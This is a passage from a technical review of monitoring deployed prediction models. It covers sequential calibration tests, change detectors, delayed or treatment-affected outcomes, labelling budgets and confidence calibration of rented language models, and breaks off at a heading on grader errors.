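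The monitor compares an upper confidence bound on the loss before deployment, calculated once from a fixed sample, with a lower bound on the loss in use, updated as outcomes arrive. The lower bound stays below the true loss at all times with a chosen probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

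The operator can use bets to find the lower bound by running the gambler's game against every possible limit at once. The lower bound is the highest limit against which the gambler has reached £40. The threshold is £40 because this bound may be wrong only 2.5% of the time, and 1/0.025 is 40. This gives the hospital an idea of how bad the error is, as well as an alarm.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images to a network trained on clean handwritten digits, tolerating an increase of up to 10 percentage points in its error rate. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest distortion to a person. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs given to a system that outputs a set of possible labels, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that raised an alarm at every visible change would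 have raised a false alarm in many of these cases.

The experiments measured errors and coverage, not O/E. The method also works with the Brier score, which mixes calibration with ranking. It doesn't apply directly to ECE because ECE isn't an average of losses for individual cases. For a calibration band, the natural quantity is y − p, whose average is the difference between the observed and predicted rates. The operator can also compare the model against a fixed limit, such as the edge of a declared band, instead of its performance before deployment.

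For data that change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running average since monitoring began. Like Ebrahim's totals since deployment, this average can hide a recent failure. If the true rate jumped to 15% after two good years, even the true running average would take about ten months to rise above 11.5%.

### Testing for perfect calibration

Other sequential tests have no tolerance. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) covers forecasts that are whole distributions, such as probabilities for a range of possible temperatures. Each forecast's probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability it gave to values up to the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the PITs fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The test is a series of bets on where the next PIT will fall, based on earlier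 PITs. The bets make money if some PIT values keep occurring too often.

Arnold and his co-authors give the example of a forecaster who plans to check a year of daily forecasts. If the forecasts are too high for six months and too low for the next six, the errors may cancel out by the end of the year. An e-process could detect the error in the first half, and the forecaster could act on it at once.

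These bets require each outcome to be known before the next forecast. If outcomes arrive h steps late, Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into h interleaved series, average the highest value each series' e-process has reached, and multiply the alarm threshold by e × ln(h) (e ≈ 2.718). For daily forecasts with a 30-day delay, the threshold rises from 20 to about 185. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) uses the same correction for weather forecasts made several steps ahead.

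For yes-or-no outcomes, *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) replaces the usual test with one based on e-values, the individual bets used to build an e-process. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) outlines an e-process for testing whether a classifier in use remains calibrated. Like the ordinary Hosmer–Lemeshow test, these tests check for perfect calibration, so they can reject a model that is still within its declared band. With the best possible bets, an e-process for perfect calibration would reject the hospital's model at a harmless O/E of 1.03 after about 60,000 patients, or two and a half years.

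### Testing for any change

Farran designed PITMonitor to detect changes in calibration. It also uses PITs but does not require them to be evenly spread. Instead, it ranks each new PIT among all the earlier ones. If the relation between predictions and outcomes is stable, every rank is equally likely, whether or not the model is calibrated. PITMonitor keeps a histogram of past ranks and bets that new ranks will fall where past ones were most common.

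Because a change could begin at any time, PITMonitor starts a new e-process at every observation and adds them up with weights. The e-process that starts at observation t has a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)). These weights add up to 1, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below 5%.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors on artificial data, using a neural network that predicted a number. Each of the 10,000 streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. ADWIN, the adaptive-window method from the previous section, performed best of the seven.

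| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Mean delay, abrupt change | 77 observations | 27 |
| Mean delay, gradual change | 189 | 27 |
| Mean delay, change spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

Both methods detected the change in every stream that had not already had a false alarm, so ADWIN did better on every measure in the table. This is probably partly because these changes make the network's errors larger, which ADWIN can detect as a rise in an average, while PITMonitor has to learn a new pattern of ranks. PITMonitor's guarantee also makes it harder for the method to raise an alarm. The e-process that starts at the change, observation 2,501, has a weight of about one in 6.3 million, so by itself it would have to grow to about 125 million to trigger one.

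ADWIN has no such guarantee. It limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but the number of tests grows as the stream gets longer. Its false alarm rate of 0.9% applies to 2,500 observations of this data. If false alarms continued at that rate, about 17% of streams would have one within 50,000 observations, which is about two years of the hospital's patients. Farran also ran all the existing detectors at their default settings, and four of them gave false alarms in more than 90% of streams. ADWIN's defaults suited this benchmark, but an operator can't assume they will suit another stream.

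PITMonitor does have advantages besides the guarantee. It can detect overconfidence that leaves the size of the errors unchanged, and it estimates when the change happened. On average, this estimate was off by 1.2 observations for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual one. For the change in three steps, the average error was 1,839 observations, because PITMonitor tends to locate the largest step instead of the first. The benchmark did not include yes-or-no outcomes like the hospital's.

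PITMonitor alone cannot show whether a model is within its declared band. It gives no alarm for a model that has always been outside its band, and it can give one when calibration improves. If the hospital's O/E has been 1.30 since deployment and a change in coding brings it down to 1.00, the alarm comes as the model enters its band. Farran suggests looking at the PITs after an alarm to see the direction of the change. The hospital would still have to compare the new O/E with the band's limits.

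### Long stable periods and restarts

PITMonitor detects changes more slowly after a long stable period. The weights of new e-processes keep falling, and the histogram contains so many old ranks that it adapts slowly to new ones. PITMonitor also ranks each new PIT against earlier observations, which increasingly include those from after the change, so the new pattern gradually starts to look normal. If the evidence grows too slowly, the signal can fade before PITMonitor raises an alarm. Farran suggests using fewer histogram bins or clearing the histogram periodically.

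The band monitor has a similar problem if λ is fixed. With λ at 0.147, two years of perfect calibration shrink M to about 10⁻⁶⁵. If the true O/E then jumps to 1.50, M takes about 40,000 patients, or 20 months, to reach 20. A monitor started on the day of the jump would take about 800 patients. Reducing λ to nearly zero while there is no sign of miscalibration prevents most of the fall in M, but the operator then has to notice when to raise λ again.

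Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every step and adding them all up with equal weight. If L is the factor for the latest step, the total is

M_new = L × (M_old + 1)

The 1 is the £1 that a new gambler brings at each step. After n steps, the gamblers have put in £n. Under the null hypothesis, whenever the operator stops, the gamblers' total is on average no more than they have put in. If the operator stops when the total reaches £80, they must have put in at least £80 on average, so the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least 80. For the hospital, each step could be a month, with L the product of that month's factors.

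The sum no longer has a 5% limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm. In exchange, the delay in detecting a change doesn't depend on how long the model had been stable, except that older e-processes may shorten it. Shin and his co-authors note that the operator can restore the 5% limit by using weights that add up to at most 1, as PITMonitor does, but the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

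The figures below show how long the hospital would wait for an alarm if the true rate rose to 13% at the start of a month. They count only the e-process that starts in that month, with λ at 0.147.

| Stable period before the change | Equal weights, threshold 80 | Weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.1 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 years | 2.1 months | 5.9 months |

### Which error to limit

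An operator can limit either the chance of ever giving a false alarm or the frequency of false alarms. The average run length measures this frequency. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that if the operator restarts the monitor after each false alarm, the rate of false alarms is one divided by the average run length.

If a model raises false alarms at a steady average rate of one every 80 months, it has a 36% chance of raising at least one in its first three years. A hospital group with 20 such models would get a false alarm about every four months. If each model instead had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the group would expect at most one among all 20, however long it ran them. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) prefer the stricter limit because an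 alarm may lead the operator to retrain or replace the model, which is expensive.

Reducing false alarms also leaves a bad model in use for longer. *KAISEN* (2026) tested this with clinical risk models and artificial drift. Raising the alarm threshold from four to eight standard deviations increased the average run length before a false alarm from 10 to 52 windows of data, but the monitor detected the drift in 38 of 48 test runs instead of 41. When it did detect the drift, the number of patients scored by the degraded model before an alarm rose from about 1,800 to 3,400. The paper recommends no default threshold because the right one depends on how much harm a delay causes and how much work it takes to review a false alarm.

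Comparing delays is harder when the operator limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) points out that the average delay can then be infinite for a method that looks for any change. A stream that changes at the very beginning looks stable, so the monitor has at least a 95% chance of never giving an alarm. The paper instead uses a bound on the delay that holds with high probability. Farran's average delays include only the streams in which PITMonitor detected the change.

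Xu applies both kinds of limit to models that predict which US borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, which can change the calibration intercept without changing the slope. Xu therefore tests the slope using only which loans were repaid early each month, given the total number repaid early, so the size of that total cannot affect the result. A tolerance test that starts once has at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly concluding that the slope is below 0.646. A change test that restarts every month averages at least 20 months before a false alarm. Another restarted monitor checks whether the intercept is within 0.10 of zero.

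Xu started the monitors in January 2016 on two models, one retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. By January 2018, the intercept monitor had raised an alarm for both. This monitor assumes a slope of 1, but Xu's initial estimate for the retrained model was 0.76, so its alarms are weaker evidence than the threshold suggests. In April 2018, the change test detected a fall in the frozen model's slope. The tolerance test had still raised no alarm for the frozen model by August 2025, and the estimated slope over the whole period was 0.76. The change test also raised an alarm for the retrained model in August 2019, because its slope had risen toward 1.

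## Monitoring when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the model's use

The detection times in the last two sections start from the day an outcome becomes available. The hospital can't confirm that a patient has not returned within 30 days until the 30 days are over, so its newest complete data are always a month old. If the true O/E jumps to 1.50 on 1 January, the hospital can't complete its January check until the start of March, and by then it has scored about 4,000 patients with predictions that are too low. At the costs assumed earlier, the 30-day wait alone costs £56,000.

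Faster statistics can't remove this wait, and other operators wait even longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that a card company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer reports it days or weeks later, and that an insurer may wait months or years to learn the truth about a claim. Payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

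### Outcomes that arrive early

Calibration estimates can mislead when some outcomes arrive sooner than others. The hospital learns of a return on the day it happens but must wait the full 30 days to record a non-return. Suppose returns are spread evenly over the 30 days. On 31 January, the hospital knows of roughly 100 of the 200 returns it expects among January's patients, and hardly any patient has completed the 30 days without returning. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, nearly all patients with a known outcome will have returned, and counting everyone else as a non-return will give an O/E of about 0.50.

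A fairer early check counts returns over the same number of days for every patient. If past records show that 60% of returns happen within ten days, 2,000 patients should produce 120 returns by day 10. The O/E for ten-day returns has a standard deviation of 0.089, not much larger than the 0.067 for the full count, and is available 20 days sooner.

The early check works only while the timing of returns stays the same. If the wards start discharging patients earlier and 70% of returns happen within ten days, the hospital will count 140 returns at the early check and get an O/E of 1.17, which is outside the band, even if the total by day 30 is still 200. Solozobov describes the same weakness in fraud monitoring, and adds that the frauds customers report quickly may not resemble the ones they report late or never notice. The hospital can reasonably use the early check as a warning, but should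 wait for the full count before deciding that the model has left its band.

### What an evidence sufficiency score measures

While outcomes are missing, an operator has to rely on old evidence. Solozobov proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how good that evidence still is. In the version for fraud, it combines four quantities:

- completeness, the share of recent decisions with a confirmed outcome (weight 0.20)
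- freshness, which falls by about 2% for every day since the latest confirmed outcomes (0.30)
- reliability, which is the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it separates fraudulent from honest payments (0.30)
- representativeness, or how closely current inputs resemble those of a reference period (0.20)

If completeness or reliability drops below a minimum, a further factor reduces the whole score.

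The score rates the evidence, not the model's calibration, so even a perfectly calibrated model's score would fall as its evidence got older. Without drift, the score fell below 0.5, Solozobov's threshold for insufficient evidence, after about 32 days without new outcomes. After 60 days, it was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 under concept drift.

Both figures come from a simulator with a built-in rate of decay for each kind of drift, so the gap between them largely reflects Solozobov's assumptions. He also calculated the score on a public dataset of 590,540 online payments, where he created concept drift by relabelling a growing share of frauds as honest. At day 60, the score was 0.372 with drift and 0.408 without, a much smaller gap than in the simulator. By day 150, when the relabelling had reduced the fraud rate to 0.2%, the score was 0.008 with drift and 0.167 without.

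A model can also be badly calibrated from the start without affecting the sufficiency score, because the score has no component that would detect this. Solozobov trained his model with frauds and honest payments weighted equally, although only 2.5% of the training payments were fraudulent. Under the prevalence correction described earlier, an output of 50% from such a model corresponds to a fraud probability of about 2.5%. The sufficiency score can help an operator decide when to look for new outcomes, but not whether a model is inside its band.

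### Tests on inputs and predictions

An operator without outcomes can still compare this month's inputs and predictions with earlier ones. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking the confidence and stability of the predictions, and how often the model predicts each class.

Such tests can miss a change in calibration. The earlier model gives 800 patients a 5% risk and 200 patients a 30% risk. If more high-risk patients arrive, any reasonable test will raise an alarm, although O/E is still 1. If a new drug instead halves the true risk of the high-risk group, O/E falls to 0.70, but there is no alarm because the inputs and predictions don't change.

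Solozobov's experiment produced both kinds of error. He combined tests on inputs, predictions and the model's uncertainty into a version of the sufficiency score that needs no outcomes to estimate reliability. It detected added input noise in all five monitoring periods, whether or not labels also changed. It never detected relabelled frauds when the inputs stayed the same. At day 60, this version of the score was 0.607 with or without the relabelling, so an operator waiting for outcomes could not have seen the difference between 0.372 and 0.408.

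The successes are less impressive than they sound. Solozobov counted a detection when the score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the added noise, but a real operator has no noise-free version of that period's data to compare with. The noise also did little harm at first. In the first period, the model's F1 score was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it, even though the input test gave its worst possible reading.

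### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Another approach estimates the model's performance from its predictions, without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the hospital flags patients with a predicted risk above 20%. About 60 of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event, so the hospital can estimate that 30% of those flags are correct. Confidence-Based Performance Estimation (CBPE), an open-source method from the monitoring company NannyML, works this way.

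The estimate is correct only if the predictions are calibrated. If the true risk of the flagged patients falls to 15%, only 15% of the flags are correct, but CBPE still gives 30%. O/E can't be usefully estimated this way, because the model's only estimate of the observed number of events is the sum of its predictions, Σp. The expected number is also Σp, so the estimated O/E is 1 for every model in every month.

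Solozobov notes that CBPE typically overestimates performance under concept drift, which is when an accurate estimate matters most. Adding confidence intervals doesn't solve this, because they reflect sampling error and not the error caused by the drift.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) improves on the basic method by adjusting the confidence scores separately for each class. It found that combining several kinds of confidence score gave the most accurate and robust estimates. But the adjustments have to come from cases with known outcomes, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that new cases behave like those. Such estimates can help track accuracy between outcome checks, but they can't serve as evidence that a model is inside its calibration band.

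Comparing the deployed model with a second one avoids some of the circularity, since two models may react differently to a change. But if both were trained on the same historical data, they can agree and both be wrong. More overrides or complaints from staff may be another sign that predictions have become worse, but Solozobov points out that these signals arrive days or weeks late and can also reflect new policies or a staff shortage.

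### What data without outcomes can and can't reveal

If only the mix of inputs has changed, an operator can reuse old outcomes. The method, called importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases of a kind that has become more common. Take the hospital that predicts 10% for everybody, whose patients are really a mixture of 800 with a 5% risk and 200 with a 30% risk. Its old records contain 40 events in the first group and 60 in the second. If the mixture changes to 600 and 400, each old patient in the first group gets a weight of 600/800 = 0.75, and each in the second a weight of 400/200 = 2. The weighted number of events is

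40 × 0.75 + 60 × 2 = 150

The model predicts 100 events, so the hospital can calculate an O/E of 1.5 on the day the patient mix changes. To do this, the hospital must record each patient's group, even though the model does not use it, and the old records must include patients from every group.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method and its main assumption, that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. It also warns that most earlier work makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, although population changes and data faults can occur together. If a faulty device makes more patients look high-risk, importance weighting treats the fault as a real change in the patients. Recalibrating on old data without weights isn't enough either, because the usual recalibration methods assume that old and new cases come from the same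 distribution (*Expectation Consistency Loss*, 2026).

If only the prevalence has changed, the predictions themselves contain information about the new rate. In the model with two risk groups, 60% of patients who had the event were in the 30% group, compared with 15.6% of those who did not. Suppose the hospital now finds 222 of every 1,000 patients in that group instead of 200. If the two percentages still hold, the new prevalence π satisfies

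0.6π + 0.156(1 − π) = 0.222

which gives π = 15%. With 1,000 patients, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if the outcomes were known. The hospital would need about seven times as many patients for the same precision.

But a rise from 200 to 222 doesn't prove that the prevalence has changed. The same observation fits several explanations, with very different consequences for calibration:

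| What changed | Events per 1,000 patients | O/E |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs | 106 | 1.00 |
| Only the prevalence | 150 | 1.42 |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | could be any number | could be any value |

The operator has to choose between these using other knowledge, such as news of an outbreak.

The last row describes a mathematical limit that no algorithm can remove. A monitor without outcomes receives only the inputs x and the predictions calculated from them. If P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same, the distribution of this data doesn't change, so the monitor detects the change no more often than it gives false alarms. Solozobov's zero detections out of five therefore follow from the design of his experiment, which left the inputs untouched.

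Some methods are meant to detect such changes by tracking how many cases fall close to a classifier's decision boundary, or how often two classifiers disagree. They work only if the change also affects the inputs, so they may miss fraudsters who copy the spending patterns of honest customers.

### Spending a small labelling budget

Sometimes an outcome exists but takes a lot of work to find. A nurse may have to read a patient's notes, or an investigator may have to examine a payment. In such cases, the operator can check a random sample.

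Suppose the hospital with two risk groups wants to know O/E to within 0.15 either way, with 95% confidence. If it samples patients completely at random, it needs

n = (1.96 / 0.15)² × (1 − p) / p = 170.7 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 1,537

patients, where p is the average risk of 10%. It can reduce this by sampling more heavily where outcomes are less predictable. The best sample from each group is proportional to the group's share of patients times √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.8 × 0.218 = 0.174 for the 5% group and 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.092 for the 30% group. About a third of the sample should therefore come from the 30% group, although it contains only a fifth of the patients. The required total falls to

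n = (0.174 + 0.092)² / (0.015 / 1.96)² ≈ 1,210

where 0.015 is the permitted error in the event rate (0.15 × 10%). To calculate O/E, the hospital multiplies the observed rate in each group by the number of patients in that group. Without this step, the extra high-risk patients in the sample would make the event rate look too high.

If nurses can review 200 patients a month, this takes six months. One month of reviews estimates O/E only to within about 0.37, which is enough to catch a gross error but not to check a band of 0.85 to 1.15. The hospital can also run an e-process on the reviews as they come in and stop early if the error is large.

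A hospital that cares mainly about one decision can concentrate its reviews on the patients that decision affects. Checking the 30% group alone to the same relative precision takes about 400 reviews, or two months, while checking the 5% group alone would take more than 3,200. But a hospital that reviews only the 30% group would miss errors among low-risk patients, such as an error caused by a new complication that the model doesn't recognize.

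The hospital has to choose patients at random within each group, because reviewing the cases that somebody complained about will make almost any model look bad. When label-free signals disagree, Solozobov suggests requesting quick confirmation of the outcomes for a sample of recent decisions. That is a sensible use of part of the budget, but the hospital should also keep sampling when none of the signals shows a problem, because the relation between inputs and outcomes can change without affecting any of them.

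### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Even complete and punctual outcomes are misleading if the model's use has changed them. Suppose a hospital's model scores 2,000 patients a month and predicts 200 events. It flags 250 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, who account for 100 of the predicted events, and the other 1,750 patients account for the rest. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents 30% of their events. The hospital now observes 70 + 100 = 170 events, so O/E is 0.85, on the lower limit of the band, although the model is as good as before. O/E would fall outside the band in roughly half of all months.

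The calibration slope also falls, from 1 to 0.78, because 28% of flagged patients have the event instead of 40%. An analyst who saw only these figures would conclude that the predictions had become too extreme. Lowering the 40% prediction to 28% could harm patients. If the hospital flags only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it would stop flagging this group, doctors would stop treating them, and their event rate would return to 40%.

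Treatment can also hide a real failure. If every patient's untreated risk rose by 18%, the model's O/E without treatment would be 1.18, outside the band. With treatment, the hospital would observe about 83 events among flagged patients and 118 among the others, for a total of 201, and the model would appear almost perfectly calibrated.

In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, and simulated doctors who treated more of the patients it flagged and prevented more of their events. The model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. AUROC can fall below 0.5, the value for a random ranking, because effective treatment prevents events among the patients ranked highest but not among those ranked lowest. Ansari,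 Admon and other colleagues first presented these results in 2025, in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*.

Predictions can also make the predicted outcome more likely. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) use a model of unplanned hospital readmissions as their case study. They note that an emergency department may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model had earlier called high-risk. A model that overestimates risk can then look calibrated, because its predictions raise the readmission rate.

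### Monitoring only the untreated patients

One way around the problem is to monitor only the patients who did not receive the extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is valid. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so an average measure such as AUROC or the overall error rate will differ between them and the whole population. But having fewer patients at one level of risk makes a calibration curve less precise there without shifting it.

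This argument needs one of two conditions. The stricter one is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The weaker one is that this holds among patients who also share the other recorded information doctors use, in which case the monitor can draw a separate curve for each kind of patient. Both conditions fail if doctors rely on something that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks.

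The weaker condition allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as its effect stays constant. For example, among patients with a prediction of 40%, doctors might treat those who look most ill, leaving an untreated group with a true risk of 30%. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 36%, the risk of the whole group has also risen by 6 percentage points. The 10-point gap between the whole group and the untreated patients is the same in both periods, so it cancels out when the hospital compares them.

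The weaker condition isn't enough to check a declared band. The hospital can learn that the risk has risen by 6 points, but not whether it rose from 40% to 46% or from 34% to 40%. It would have to know the size of the gap to tell whether the model is inside the band. The condition also requires the gap to be constant in percentage points, so it doesn't support a test for changes in log-odds.

If doctors trust a model more, there are fewer untreated patients to learn from. Suppose doctors in the example leave 10% of flagged patients untreated. That is 25 patients a month with ten expected events, and their O/E has a standard deviation of 0.24. It would take about 13 months of data to bring that down to 0.067, the standard deviation of the hospital's usual monthly check. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that excessive trust delayed detection substantially when the error was concentrated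 among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the error affected low-risk patients equally.

They also tested what happens if doctors change how they choose patients at the moment the model deteriorates, for example because they notice something is wrong. In the worst case, the chance of detecting the error fell by 30%. On real data, their method raised an alarm during the covid-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea after surgery, while a version they retrained continually stayed calibrated.

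### Outcomes that never happen

A hospital can learn something from a treated patient's outcome, even if treatment has changed it, but a lender that rejects an applicant learns nothing about whether that person would have repaid. Suppose a repaid loan earns £300 and a default costs £2,000, so lending is profitable only when the risk of default is below 13%. If the lender rejects everyone above that limit, it can check the model's calibration among the people it accepts, but its records would look the same whether a prediction of 25% was right or completely wrong.

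Accepting a few high-risk applicants doesn't solve the problem if loan officers choose them. An officer may make an exception for somebody with large savings that the model doesn't consider. If 25% of applicants with a predicted risk of 25% would default, but only 15% of the chosen ones do, the lender will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk.

Doctors call this verification bias. Feng and colleagues explain that a test result often influences whether a patient gets the biopsy that would show whether the test was right. Statisticians have studied the problem since at least 1983, and their methods for it overlap with those for estimating treatment effects because both are used to infer outcomes that nobody observed.

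The lender could accept a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. It would need about 510 such loans to measure O/E to within 0.15 at a prediction of 25%. If the prediction is right, about 128 of them would default, and the lender would lose about £141,000 after interest from the others. It could spread this loss over several years, or sample mostly applicants whose predictions are just above the limit, where it loses less on each loan and an error is most likely to change a decision.

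### Withholding predictions

A hospital can do something similar by hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. Their doctors treat them as they would have without the model, so the hospital can use their outcomes to check how good the model's predictions are under ordinary care. Random selection solves the problem of unrecorded information because doctors don't choose which patients go without the prediction.

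It can also harm patients. If the hospital withholds its predictions for 10% of flagged patients, and these patients then go untreated, it gets the same 25 patients a month as above. Over the 13 months needed for a precise result, about 134 of them would have the event, and treatment would have prevented 40 of those events.

Ansari and colleagues compare this to a randomized trial that never ends, and consider it harder to justify once the model is part of standard care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence outcomes, lists hold-out groups as a way to get unbiased data but notes that randomized tests may be unethical. The case for withholding predictions is strongest soon after deployment, when nobody yet knows whether acting on them helps.

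Randomizing treatment doesn't always speed up detection. In their 2023 simulations, Feng and colleagues compared doctors who closely followed the model with a scheme that usually assigned the recommended treatment but sometimes assigned the other one. The scheme was faster at detecting errors in predictions for the less common treatment, because more patients received that treatment, but slower at detecting errors in predictions for the more common one.

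Before setting up a permanent hold-out group, an operator can test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a method that intervenes on a set number of cases and returns a yes or no answer. Doctors' trust in a model may change, so the paper also describes how to repeat the test over time.

### Surrogate outcomes

Some hospitals may prefer to follow a result that matters in itself, such as the total number of returns or deaths. Such totals are weak evidence about the model, although a fall from 200 returns a month to 170 would suggest that it is doing some good. Ansari and colleagues point out that results may fail to improve because doctors ignore the predictions or have no effective treatment, and may improve because of the season or other changes in care.

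The number of returns is even weaker evidence about calibration. If a model doubled everyone's odds, doctors who treat the 250 patients with the highest scores would still treat the same people. The number of returns would not change, although the model's probabilities would be far outside the band. A hospital should use surrogate outcomes to decide whether the model is worth having, and something else to check its probabilities.

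### Modelling the treatment

The remaining option is to estimate what would have happened without the model's influence. Simply adding treatment as an input to the model is risky. In ordinary hospital records, sicker patients receive more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment increases risk. It would then raise its prediction for a treated patient when the treatment had lowered the true risk, making the apparent error larger.

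Feng and colleagues instead reweight the outcomes. If a patient had a 20% chance of receiving no follow-up appointment and received none, that patient counts as five, to represent similar patients who did get one. This fails when doctors always follow the model, because then nobody is left to represent the patients who got an appointment, and an accurate model makes that more likely. When doctors choose the treatment, the hospital also has to estimate these chances from records of how they used the model before monitoring began.

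In their preferred method for the case study, which doesn't use the weights, the model makes two predictions for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without. The monitor compares the outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received, and raises an alarm if predictions are too extreme in any of several groups. In the simulations, this was consistently the most powerful of the methods that correctly adjusted for treatment. It works with ordinary records if doctors don't rely on unrecorded information, but it needs a model designed to make both predictions. A monitor that ignored treatment raised an alarm fastest when the whole population changed, because treatment had already made the model look worse before the change. In other simulations, it was among the slowest.

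Ansari and colleagues correct the observed event rate using an estimate of how well the treatment works. They calculate

effect of the model = (effect of treatment after deployment × share treated after) − (effect before × share treated before)

and subtract the result from the observed event rate. In the example, treatment lowers the risk of flagged patients from 40% to 28%, an effect of −12 percentage points. If nobody received it before deployment and 12.5% of patients receive it now, the effect of the model is −12 × 0.125 = −1.5 points. The observed rate is 8.5%, so the rate without the model would be 8.5 + 1.5 = 10%, and O/E is back to 1.00.

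The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect of treatment. The hospital observes 70 events among flagged patients and has to work out how many there would have been:

| Share of events the treatment is assumed to prevent | Events without treatment, flagged patients | Corrected O/E |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 140 | 1.20 |

If the hospital knows only that the treatment prevents between 20% and 50% of events, it can't tell whether the model is inside the band. Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can bias the estimate of the treatment's effect. This error is smaller when the model mainly changes who receives a scarce treatment, rather than how many people do. In a full intensive care unit, for example, a model can't increase the number of transfers, so a constant bias largely cancels out.

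In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected estimate of the share of flags that were right was off by about 65% when treatment became 16 percentage points more common, while the corrected estimates stayed close to the truth. The paper also gives a correction for calibration plots but doesn't show results for it. The method applies to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its flags.

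The outcomes of unflagged patients need no correction if doctors treat those patients just as they did before deployment. The hospital in the example can then calculate O/E for its 1,750 unflagged patients every month, with a standard deviation of 0.097, and use an ordinary chart to look for errors in the predictions for them. It still needs untreated patients, withheld predictions or a good estimate of the treatment's effect to check the predictions for the 250 patients it flags.

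## Language models and changes in the serving system

The hospital runs its risk model on its own computers, and the model changes only when staff change it. Many organisations instead rent a large language model from a provider and access it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The provider can change the model, or the machines and software that run it, without telling its customers. Anyone monitoring a rented model therefore has to consider changes in the service as well as in the world.

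Suppose the hospital rents a language model to read 2,000 discharge letters a month. For each letter, the model names the patient's main diagnosis and gives a confidence. If the confidences average 88% and the model is calibrated, about 240 of the diagnoses will be wrong.

### What can be calibrated

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence based on token probabilities, on the model's own statement of its confidence, and on agreement between repeated answers. An operator can also use scores from a separate model that classifies or judges text.

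| Source of the probability | How the operator gets it | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model assigned to its answer | The answer is true |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | The answer is true |
| Agreement across samples | Ask many times and take the share of the most common answer | The most common answer is true |
| Classifier or judge score | Read the second model's score for a text | The label matches one from a reliable person or test |

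Token probabilities suit multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. For longer answers, Ma and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens. A twenty-token answer with a probability of 95% for each token then gets a confidence of only 36%, even if every other likely wording means the same thing. Many providers do not disclose token probabilities, which is one reason researchers often use stated confidence.

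Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree in meaning avoids the problem of differences in wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The disadvantage is that each question takes 50 requests.

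The operator also has to decide whether to count right or wrong answers as the event. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Counting right answers gives an O/E of 79/88 = 0.90, inside the hospital's band of 0.85 to 1.15. Counting wrong answers gives 21/12 = 1.75, far outside the band. If right answers are the event, a model with 88% average confidence cannot exceed the upper limit, because even a perfect score would give only 100/88 = 1.14. The hospital should count wrong answers, since those are what it wants to predict.

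### Errors in the grader

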